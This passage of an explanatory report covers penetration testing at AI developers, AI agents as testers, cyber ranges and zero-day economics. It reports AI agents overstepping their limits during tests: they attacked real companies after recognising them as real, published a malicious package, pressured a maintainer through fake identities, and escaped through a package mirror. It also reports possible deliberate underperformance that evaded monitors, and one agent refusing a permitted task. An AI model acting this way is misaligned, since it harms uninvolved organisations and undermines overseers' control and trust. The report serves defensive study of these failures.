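| 4 | Used the evaluation credential from the laptop | Nothing that reached the blue team | Never |
| 8 | Started a job in the release project | The job and the credential used | Never |
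| 9 | Read the decoy on the shared disk | Nothing | Never |
| 9 | Sent the decoy out | The volume of data, with an alarm | After three hours, when it cut the connection |

By then the testers had sent out 108 gigabytes, about 11 per cent of the file. The blue team succeeded in preventing the theft of the complete file. But the testers had been inside for eight days, and descriptions of the company's training methods would have been small enough to send out without setting off the same alarm.

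### Joint review, repair and retest

Under the ECB's framework, the testers deliver their report within four weeks of the attack's end. The blue team then writes its own report, listing what it detected at each step of the attack. Within ten weeks, the two teams go through the attack together in a replay. They then do purple teaming (red and blue combined), in which they can try variations and discuss what the blue team would have done. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), a separate guide to purple teaming, recommends adding the gaps the teams find to the company's repair plan.

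In the invented test, the blue team had records of the log reading and the new job, but no rule to raise an alarm for either. It wrote one rule for an account that opens logs from more than 20 teams in an hour, and another for an evaluation credential that starts a job outside its own project. It had no record of anyone reading the shared disk, so the company now keeps such records wherever it stores weights, and any attempt to open the decoy raises an alarm. The blue team also began collecting records of where each machine identity logs in, because the evaluation credential should never appear on a laptop.

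The alarm on day 1 had worked, but the analyst made a mistake. Analysts must now phone the employee before they dismiss such an alarm.

The testers repeat each step to see whether the new alarms go off. The rule about job logs fails at first because the records reach the blue team only once a night. The two teams might have missed this if they had only discussed the rule in a meeting.

Cancelling the exposed credential would close the path, but another leaked credential could reopen it, so the developer also limits the evaluation service to its own project and deletes the temporary copies. NIST advises looking for the root cause of each finding, which is often a fault in how the company works. Here, the release team made its own copies because getting approval to use the main store took a day. If the developer doesn't speed up approvals, the team will probably make more copies.

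NIST also advises trying repairs on a test system first and following the company's usual procedure for changes, even when administrators are eager to fix a flaw overnight. The testers then check the repair by repeating the original attack exactly. A cheaper alternative is to have the people responsible sign a statement that they have made the repairs, but NIST warns that this carries risks. An exact repeat shows only that the original path is closed, so the testers should also try close variations, such as using a credential from a different service.

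### What a clean result proves

The same testers might have overlooked the job logs and found no path. The path would still have been there.

If each test finds an existing path with probability q, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.4, three tests all miss it with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. It would take six tests to bring this below 5 per cent. NIST suggests that a yearly test may be enough, and the ECB normally expects one every three years, so six tests would span five years on NIST's schedule and 15 on the ECB's. An AI developer would have replaced most of the tested systems long before then.

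The 22 per cent is the chance of missing a path that exists, which differs from the chance that one exists after three clean tests. The latter also depends on how likely a path seemed beforehand. If the developer thought that there was an 80 per cent chance of a path, three clean tests should lower its estimate to

(0.8 × 0.216) / (0.8 × 0.216 + 0.2) ≈ 46 per cent.

That is a useful reduction but hardly a reason to relax.

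Testers are also much more likely to find at least one attack path than to find them all. If there are five paths and a test has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each, it has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one but only a 1 per cent chance of finding all five. A developer may therefore still have open paths after repairing everything in a long report.

The value 0.4 is only an illustration. A developer could estimate its own q by planting harmless weaknesses before a test and counting how many the testers find, although planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

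Real tests are not independent, because the testers tend to miss the same things each time. Suppose half of the possible paths run through systems open to testing, where each test finds a path 80 per cent of the time. The other half run through a training cluster that the rules always exclude, so no test finds those. The average q is still 0.4, but the chance that three tests all miss a path is now

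0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 50 per cent.

That is more than twice the figure for independent tests. For paths through the cluster, the chance stays at 100 per cent no matter how many tests the developer buys.

Tests can miss weaknesses even in systems that are not excluded. A firm may send the same people with the same tools each time, and scanners share the blind spots about AI software that Yang and colleagues describe. NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an announced test and loosen them afterwards. Some methods are also off limits to every tester. The ECB forbids blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, although RAND lists bribery and blackmail among the ways to steal model weights.

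A developer can make its tests less alike by changing the testing firm, the starting point and the excluded systems, and by not announcing every test. It can also show new testers the old reports and ask them to look elsewhere. If this works, their chance of finding what earlier testers missed could be higher than the formula for independent tests gives.

A clean result shows that one group of testers, using permitted methods from one starting point, did not reach the goal in the time they had. The ECB calls its tests "snapshots" and doesn't award a pass or a fail. If the blue team kept catching the testers early, the developer has evidence that its defences work, but it learns much less about how it would fare against a more patient intruder if the testers ran out of time without being noticed.

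### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* says that SpecterOps, a security company, carries out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) dates this announcement to March 2025. In April 2026, when OpenAI chose SpecterOps for a programme that gives security companies access to models with advanced hacking abilities, SpecterOps also cited its work with OpenAI's red team and defenders. SpecterOps (2026) confirms the relationship, but the company is a supplier to OpenAI and benefits from its programme, so it isn't an independent judge of OpenAI's security.

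These statements don't say how many attacks there were, which goals the testers reached or how long OpenAI's blue team took to notice the attacks. They also don't make clear whether the attacks covered the research sandboxes that agents escaped from in July 2026. If they did, the testers either missed the escape path or worked before it existed. Some of the weaknesses were zero-days, which even good testers might have missed. If the attacks didn't cover the sandboxes, the rules of engagement left out an important system.

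OpenAI also invites reports from the public. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*, it raised its largest bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, for serious flaws in its infrastructure as well as its products. It has published more about its work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says this work included end-to-end security testing of its products and led to fixes. But testing a product that customers use is different from testing the cluster or the weight store.

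Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at capable non-state attackers. They cover an intrusion from first entry through lateral movement to exfiltration, and two people must authorise access to model weights. Anthropic conceded in its report on these protections that their first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". A list of controls can't show how often skilled testers get past them.

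Developers have a good reason to keep full test reports secret. NIST warns that such information would give an adversary a "blueprint and roadmap" for breaking in, and the ECB has everyone involved refer to the tested company by a code name. But under the ECB's framework, the responsible authority also signs an attestation after each test, which describes no vulnerabilities. It records the dates, the length of the attack, the functions tested or left out, and whether the testers met the required standards. An AI developer could publish the same information, along with how many goals the testers reached and how long the blue team took to notice the testers. Readers would have more reason to believe it if somebody other than the developer signed it, as in the ECB's system.

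## AI agents as penetration testers

If people test a developer's systems once a year, anything built after a test can go unexamined for months. An AI agent can do part of the same work for the price of the computing it uses, so a developer could run one every night. But an agent may attack systems without permission, and several did so in 2026.

### How a testing agent works

A testing agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. The model only reads and writes text. The scaffold gives the model a goal, rules and a list of tools, such as a command line and a network scanner.

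Suppose the goal is to find a route from a researcher's account to a decoy weights file. The model first proposes listing the files the account can open. The scaffold does this and returns the list as text. The list includes other teams' job logs, so the model next proposes searching them for credentials. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of a single scan of a large network can take up much of that limit. So the agent keeps notes on what it has tried, what it has found and what it still plans to do. Without these notes, it may repeat failed steps or lose track of a credential it found hours earlier.

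*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold called ARTEMIS that divides the work among several agents. A supervisor keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. Another module checks whether each reported flaw is real and new. When a session gets too long, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the rest and carries on. It worked for 16 hours this way, while OpenAI's Codex reported that its work was complete in under 20 minutes.

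### What many cheap attempts change

A human tester with ten promising leads will probably follow only the best few. One professional in the study noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS started a new sub-agent whenever a scan turned up something interesting, and ran as many as eight at once.

A developer can also have an agent repeat the whole test far more often than a yearly test by people allows. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular attack path, the probability that 30 independent runs all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

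However, runs of the same model are far from independent. Eight of the ten professionals in the study found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a remote-control tool. ARTEMIS, which works badly with graphical interfaces, missed it. The agent looked up known flaws in the tool, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. If a model has almost no chance of finding an attack path, running it 30 times won't help much.

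The researchers then picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying strength. It found each flaw at least once. Evidently it could exploit them but had failed to identify where to look. A developer will therefore get more from 30 runs that differ in model, starting account and hints than from 30 copies of the same run.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

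Lin and colleagues gave ten professionals and several agents the same target, a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours of working time. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

The score for each valid finding depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (D), how hard it was to exploit (E) and how much damage it could do (W, from 1 to 8). A flaw that the tester exploited earned D + E + W, and one that the tester only confirmed earned D − 0.2E + W. Testers therefore scored higher when they proved what an attacker could do.

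ARTEMIS ran twice, once with a mixture of models and once with OpenAI's GPT-5 alone. The table shows the four highest scorers, the GPT-5 run, and the best of the other agents.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Damage score | Difficulty score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
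| Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The mixed-model run came second overall. It would have come third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings, so its high place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, but the result comes from a single run. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when running in ARTEMIS but only two when running in Codex, which suggests that the scaffold matters a great deal. Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS used one of the same models without refusals.

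Seven of the 22 findings from the two ARTEMIS runs were invalid, compared with two of 71 from the professionals. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers couldn't open its page.

The study's headline cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for the GPT-5 run. The run that placed second cost $59 an hour. Neither the $18 nor the $59 includes the cost of the researcher who watched each session or the university employee who watched the network.

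The testers also did not face normal defences, because the university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. The professionals had less time than the week or two a commercial test usually takes. Even so, the result is striking for models that are now more than a year old.

The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but none of them found more than 13. This supports using several different kinds of tester, one of which could be an AI agent.

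### Simulated networks and the missing defenders

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. It has about 20 machines in four sections, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

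Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

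The rise from three to six could be chance. Two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more in about one in four such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Nobody defended these networks, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later report by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found a similar limit. OpenAI's newest model solved all the short exercises in attacking networks but succeeded in only 52 per cent of the exercises in evasion, practically the same as its predecessor,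 GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added defenders that were also AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour each while another copy of the model defended them. The attacker's score was the number of flags, or hidden pieces of data, it captured.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
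|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent on one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine did little good because the attacker went through an unguarded one with the same flaw. The zeros are less decisive than they look because, on the larger network, the defenders achieved them by making every server unreachable. The scoring didn't count this as a failure, although a real company's customers and employees would have lost access along with the attacker.

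The researchers also tried two more realistic exercises, in which the defender had a 30-minute start, a map of the network and its administrator passwords. In one, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In the other, the attacker took 45 per cent fewer machines and worked at a third of its earlier speed. A smaller defending model, made by the company that led the research, noticed the attacker ten times faster in the second exercise. But it left the stolen passwords unchanged and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines.

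Active defence makes these attacks harder, although the study can't show how an agent would fare against an experienced blue team that has to keep a business running.

### A test of an AI research platform

AISI has also used agents on its own systems, which resemble an AI developer's more closely than a university network does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers spent two weeks using agents to attack a staging copy of their research platform, a separate version for testing that had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access, much as human testers do in an assumed-breach test.

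One model found a chain of five weaknesses that let a researcher access other researchers' work and data. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Those sums do not include the engineers' time. The easiest method to set up was having a model read the platform's source code and list the problems. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these turned out to be harmless, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere. Only the most experienced engineers could identify those cases, so this method took the most human time even though it looked cheapest. Agents that attacked the running system produced fewer findings, but those findings were more reliable.

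The exercise also tested two alerting systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

### Agents that left the test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

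All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden data. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It found a real company with the same name and broke into that instead, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model continued even after writing in its reasoning that the company was real.

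Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry for its fictional target to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that the internet it saw was simulated.

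The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but three unplanned incidents are very weak evidence for that.

The models used unsophisticated attacks, mostly exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

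OpenAI (2026) disclosed a very similar case in August. Its models were also in an Irregular test that was mistakenly connected to the internet, and they also attacked a real website that shared a fictional company's name. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other AI developers in the same environment.

AISI connected its test to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July, with the developers' filters against dangerous hacking switched off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

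In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The nine runs with misbehavior were therefore not independent, and 9/43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

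AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test on 28 July, three days after the activity began. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It admits that in several cases the attack failed only because an attentive person stopped it.

One likely cause was the difficulty of the task. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the range look impossible to solve without going outside it. But agents also left the range in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions can't be the full explanation.

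### Scope in words and scope in the network

A human tester who reads a list of permitted systems usually understands that everything else is forbidden. AISI's instructions listed the networks to attack and some systems to avoid but, as OpenAI notes, didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI had assumed that well-trained models wouldn't need such instructions.

Anthropic thinks that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed what was in scope. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that in AISI's later tests Astra sometimes went outside its scope even when the instructions stated it explicitly. Its out-of-scope actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, the kind that Mythos 5 had attempted on a real open-source project.

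OpenAI nevertheless reports that Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than Sol. OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both reports may be right, because a model can keep to its scope better than its predecessor and still sometimes leave it, and ordinary coding seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone.

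A network rule applies however the model interprets its situation. The operator can place a firewall outside the agent's machine that blocks connections to all but listed addresses. Such a rule would have blocked the attacks in all three of Anthropic's incidents. The agent can still get its tools from an internal package mirror. Before the test begins, the operator should try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. This check would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environment. The operator can also give fictional companies web addresses ending in ".example" or ".test", which no real company can own.

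Network rules also have gaps. If a test needs a public website, a simple rule that lets the agent download a program from the site may also let it post messages there. An agent can still damage a system that is in scope, for instance by overloading it. The software that enforces the rules may have flaws, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through a package mirror.

Live supervision covers some of these gaps. In the ARTEMIS study, a researcher watched every session and could kill the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. No agent went out of scope, but the models were much weaker than those of 2026. AISI previously relied on general security monitoring, which caught the agents only after they had acted. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

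### Who answers for the damage

An AI agent that attacks the wrong company can't be sued or prosecuted as a human professional can, so responsibility has to rest with the people and organisations behind it. In the Irregular cases, at least two organisations could be responsible. The AI developer supplied a model with its usual safeguards off, and Irregular supplied an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

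Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who says the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A contract between them could settle who pays whom, but the companies that the models broke into never signed it or consented to a test. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise is about fixing its processes and leaves open who would compensate a victim.

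The party that controls the network is usually best placed to prevent harm, so it makes sense to hold that party responsible first. But a developer that asks for a test with the safeguards off has created much of the risk and shouldn't be able to pass all of it to a contractor. Before the test, the two should agree in writing who checks the network boundary, who watches the agent, who can stop it and who warns outsiders. OpenAI has promised to review how it settles these matters with its testers.

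Warning those affected can be difficult. When Anthropic published its report, it was still trying to reach the third organisation. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. Removing this material also keeps other agents from using it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model took advantage of the progress a different model had made against a target. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

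### Testing every night, or holding back

Attackers can use agents before defenders settle these questions. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code a set of hacking exercises. Almost no one in an earlier study had solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and help from chatbots. Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the people directing it used no specialist knowledge. AISI estimates that the best models anyone can download are only four to seven months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks. If a developer refuses to use agents, an intruder's agent may therefore find a way in before the developer does.

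Frequent testing also suits the way AI developers work. If an engineer opens a path for attackers on Monday by giving a job too many permissions, an agent that runs every night could report it on Tuesday. A yearly test might not happen for another 11 months.

The first argument for holding back is that frequent testing gives rare failures many chances to occur. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer making 1,000 runs a day would expect a bad run every three or four weeks. The real rate could be far higher or lower, since it depends on the model, the task and the network controls.

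The agent is itself a security risk to the network. Some models refuse to do penetration testing with their usual safeguards on, so the developer may have to run one with fewer. As it tests, the agent also collects working credentials and a record of every attack path it finds, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

Engineers also need to check the reports. If each nightly run produced 11 findings, as the ARTEMIS runs did, and each took an hour to check, one engineer would need more than a full working day. Most findings would be repeats after the first few nights, and software can remove many of those, but AISI's experience suggests that the engineers with the least time to spare will have to check the rest.

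When an agent reports no flaws, it may also have underperformed on purpose. Futurum reports that under adversarial testing, Astra could do this in ways that even purpose-built monitors missed. There is no evidence that an agent has hidden a flaw from a developer whose system it was testing, but a developer shouldn't rely on a model's report that its own sandbox is secure.

AISI's exercise offers a reasonable middle course. A developer can run agents often against a staging copy with no real data and no open route to the internet. AISI found that the flaws in its copy applied equally to the live platform. For live systems, the developer can have a person approve each step before the scaffold carries it out, as AISI's security researcher did. This makes the agent much slower, but the harm from a mistake on a live training cluster could far outweigh the time saved.

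## The life of a zero-day, from discovery to patch

Testers, AI agents and intruders all sometimes find zero-days. The harm a zero-day does depends on who finds it, how long they keep it secret, and how quickly users install a patch once one exists.

### Six dates

Suppose that on 1 March 2023 a programmer introduces a flaw into a program for serving models. A researcher finds it in June 2024 and sells it, and the buyer first uses it in an attack on 1 September. The maker learns of the flaw on 10 June 2025, when a victim reports a break-in, and releases a patch on 1 July. One AI developer installs the patch on 13 August. The last user of the old version may not replace it for years.

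The developer's zero-day exposure lasted 303 days, from 1 September 2024 to 1 July 2025. During that time, somebody was exploiting the flaw and the developer had no patch to install. Its N-day exposure lasted 43 days, from 1 July to 13 August. A policy of installing every patch within a week would have cut the N-day exposure to seven days, but it would not have shortened the zero-day exposure. Only the maker could have done that, by learning of the flaw earlier or repairing it faster.

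Some researchers stop counting a flaw as a zero-day once the maker learns of it, and others once the public does. But users had no patch to install between 10 June and 1 July, so it makes sense to count those three weeks as zero-day exposure too.

In 2025, criminals exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program for running a company's finances and other operations. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, reports that the exploitation had begun by 9 August, weeks before a patch came out. In late September the criminals emailed executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen their data. Even a customer who installed every patch on the day of its release would have been exposed in August.

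The same flaw can be a zero-day for one victim and an N-day for another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards.

### How long attacks went unnoticed

Zero-day attacks are hard to measure while they are happening because defenders don't yet know what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past attacks instead. Their employer, the antivirus company Symantec, had records of the program files that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. The researchers took flaws already in the CVE catalogue, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the public announcement of the flaw it exploited, attackers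 had used the flaw as a zero-day.

Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days. Most of the attacks reached only a few computers.

After a flaw became public, the number of attacks using it grew by a factor of between two and 100,000. If the developer's daily risk in the invented example was one unit before the patch and 100 units after it, the 303 zero-day days carry 303 units of risk and the 43 N-day days carry 4,300. Patching within a week would reduce the total by 78 per cent, from 4,603 units to 1,003, even though it removes only 36 of the 346 days. A company that the first attackers had targeted would benefit much less, because its risk was already high before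 the patch.

These measurements are about 15 years old and cover only 18 flaws. They also leave out any attack that nobody discovered or that left no program file on a Symantec customer's computer, so the longest attacks may be missing.

### How long a flaw stays secret

People who keep zero-days rarely let outsiders count them. For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, however, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had access to the records of a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

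Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long the flaws behind 127 of these exploits stayed secret after BUSBY found them. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. To calculate it, they had to assume a shape for the rest of the survival curve, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended.

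No characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. Flaws in open-source programs had an estimated life of 6.5 years and those in closed-source programs 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI developers run a lot of open-source software, and this is weak evidence that defenders find its flaws about as quickly as those in closed-source software.

Some flaws disappeared without anyone noticing them, because programmers had rewritten the surrounding code for other reasons. Updating to the newest version can therefore remove a zero-day by luck, a small exception to the rule that updating helps only against N-days. Other flaws were in products that their makers had abandoned, so they will never be patched.

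Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery. For each year of the data, they calculated the share of the stock that other people had found and made public, then removed those flaws before the next year's calculation. The median yearly share was 5.76 per cent, which they usually give as 5.7.

If every secret flaw has the same chance r of becoming public each year, the share still private after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. With r = 0.057, about 75 per cent (0.943⁵) would still be private after five years. With r = 0.5, about 3 per cent would be.

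However, the 75 per cent doesn't fit RAND's own finding that half the flaws were public after 5.07 years, which implies a yearly rate of about 12.8 per cent. One reason is that the 5.76 per cent is a median, which gives little weight to the worst years, and the yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The yearly figure also includes flaws that code rewrites had removed or whose status was uncertain, while the survival analysis excluded both.

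| Yearly chance of becoming public | Still private after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.8% (implied by RAND's median lifespan) | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

AI tools that search for flaws could move the true rate towards the bottom row. Even in 2017, some people in the trade thought RAND's lifespans were too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average at about one year and the maximum at three. RAND's data support him a little. Of the nine exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders, the seven whose flaws became public had lasted less than 18 months on average.

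All of RAND's figures count only flaws that became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, RAND would still have counted the flaw as secret.

### How many zero-days attackers use

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. They count a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available.

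According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could say who was behind the exploitation in 42 of the 90 cases. It attributed 18, some tentatively, to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten more to espionage groups linked to China and nine to criminals. 2025 was the first year they attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

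Of the 90 flaws, 43 were in products made for organisations, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Attackers like these devices because they sit at the edge of a network, have wide access to it and often can't run monitoring software. The lack of monitoring is also why Google thinks it has probably undercounted attacks on them.

The total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but that doesn't show that the danger has been stable. The total counts a flaw used against one person the same as one used against thousands of companies. Some phone hacks in 2025 needed three or more flaws, which pushed the total up, while attackers who avoided detection kept it down.

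In a 2025 espionage campaign of particular interest to AI developers, intruders stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that such material could help the thieves find new zero-days in the victims' products and then attack the victims' customers.

### Who buys exploits, and for how much

The exploits in RAND's data took a median of 22 days to build once BUSBY had found the flaw, and 71 per cent took a month or less. Finding the flaw usually takes longer. But Ablon and Bogart conclude that labour accounts for less of an exploit's price than scarcity and value to the buyer. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid around $1 million for a way to unlock a single iPhone, and many people suspected the method was a zero-day.

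In 2012 Bilge and Dumitras put the price of a zero-day exploit at $5,000 to $250,000, with exploits for Windows, iPhones and the main web browsers sometimes costing more than $100,000. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, gave a more recent figure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). He described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling him its model could look for new flaws in other people's systems on the open internet.

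Canal's figure is one prospective buyer's estimate. If it is roughly right, a zero-day costs more than the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a lone professional attacker's operation. A crime syndicate with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes could buy 10 to 20 zero-days if it spent money on nothing else.

Some buyers want the flaw fixed, including companies with bug bounties and the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest. In 2012 the Initiative paid up to $10,000 for an exploit, while buyers who wanted exploits for offensive use paid up to 25 times as much. The gap may be smaller now, at least for some targets. The $200,000 prize for breaking VMware's ESXi in 2026 was twice Canal's upper figure.

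### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

A government that finds or buys a zero-day can tell the maker, so that everyone who uses the software gets a patch, or it can keep the flaw for spying, sabotage or testing its own defences. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) describes how disclosures by WikiLeaks and a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers drew attention to the stockpiles of US intelligence agencies.

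Governments can defend keeping flaws secret by pointing to operations that depended on them, such as the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme using four zero-days in Microsoft's software. They can also argue that disclosure does little good if rivals seldom find the same flaws, because the government loses an exploit while its rivals keep theirs.

Ablon and Bogart offer two possible reasons for the low rediscovery rate. Software may contain so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case patching one flaw protects users only modestly. Or flaws may be so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to succeed. Either reason could justify keeping a flaw secret, but the first also weakens the case for secrecy, because an agency that discloses one of many flaws can find another.

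Critics object that a low rate for one flaw doesn't make a stockpile safe. With 20 flaws, each with an independent 5.7 per cent chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 per cent. RAND's rate also omits flaws that an adversary finds and uses quietly, which is the case critics fear most. BASIC's *Zero Days, Millions in damage* faults RAND's data and assumptions and argues that agencies put everyone at risk when they deliberately leave flaws open.

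The rediscovery rate also leaves out thefts and leaks, which can expose a whole stockpile at once. None of the exploit developers who spoke to RAND believed they had lost an exploit through a leak or a customer's operation, but they admitted they don't know what their customers do with the exploits.

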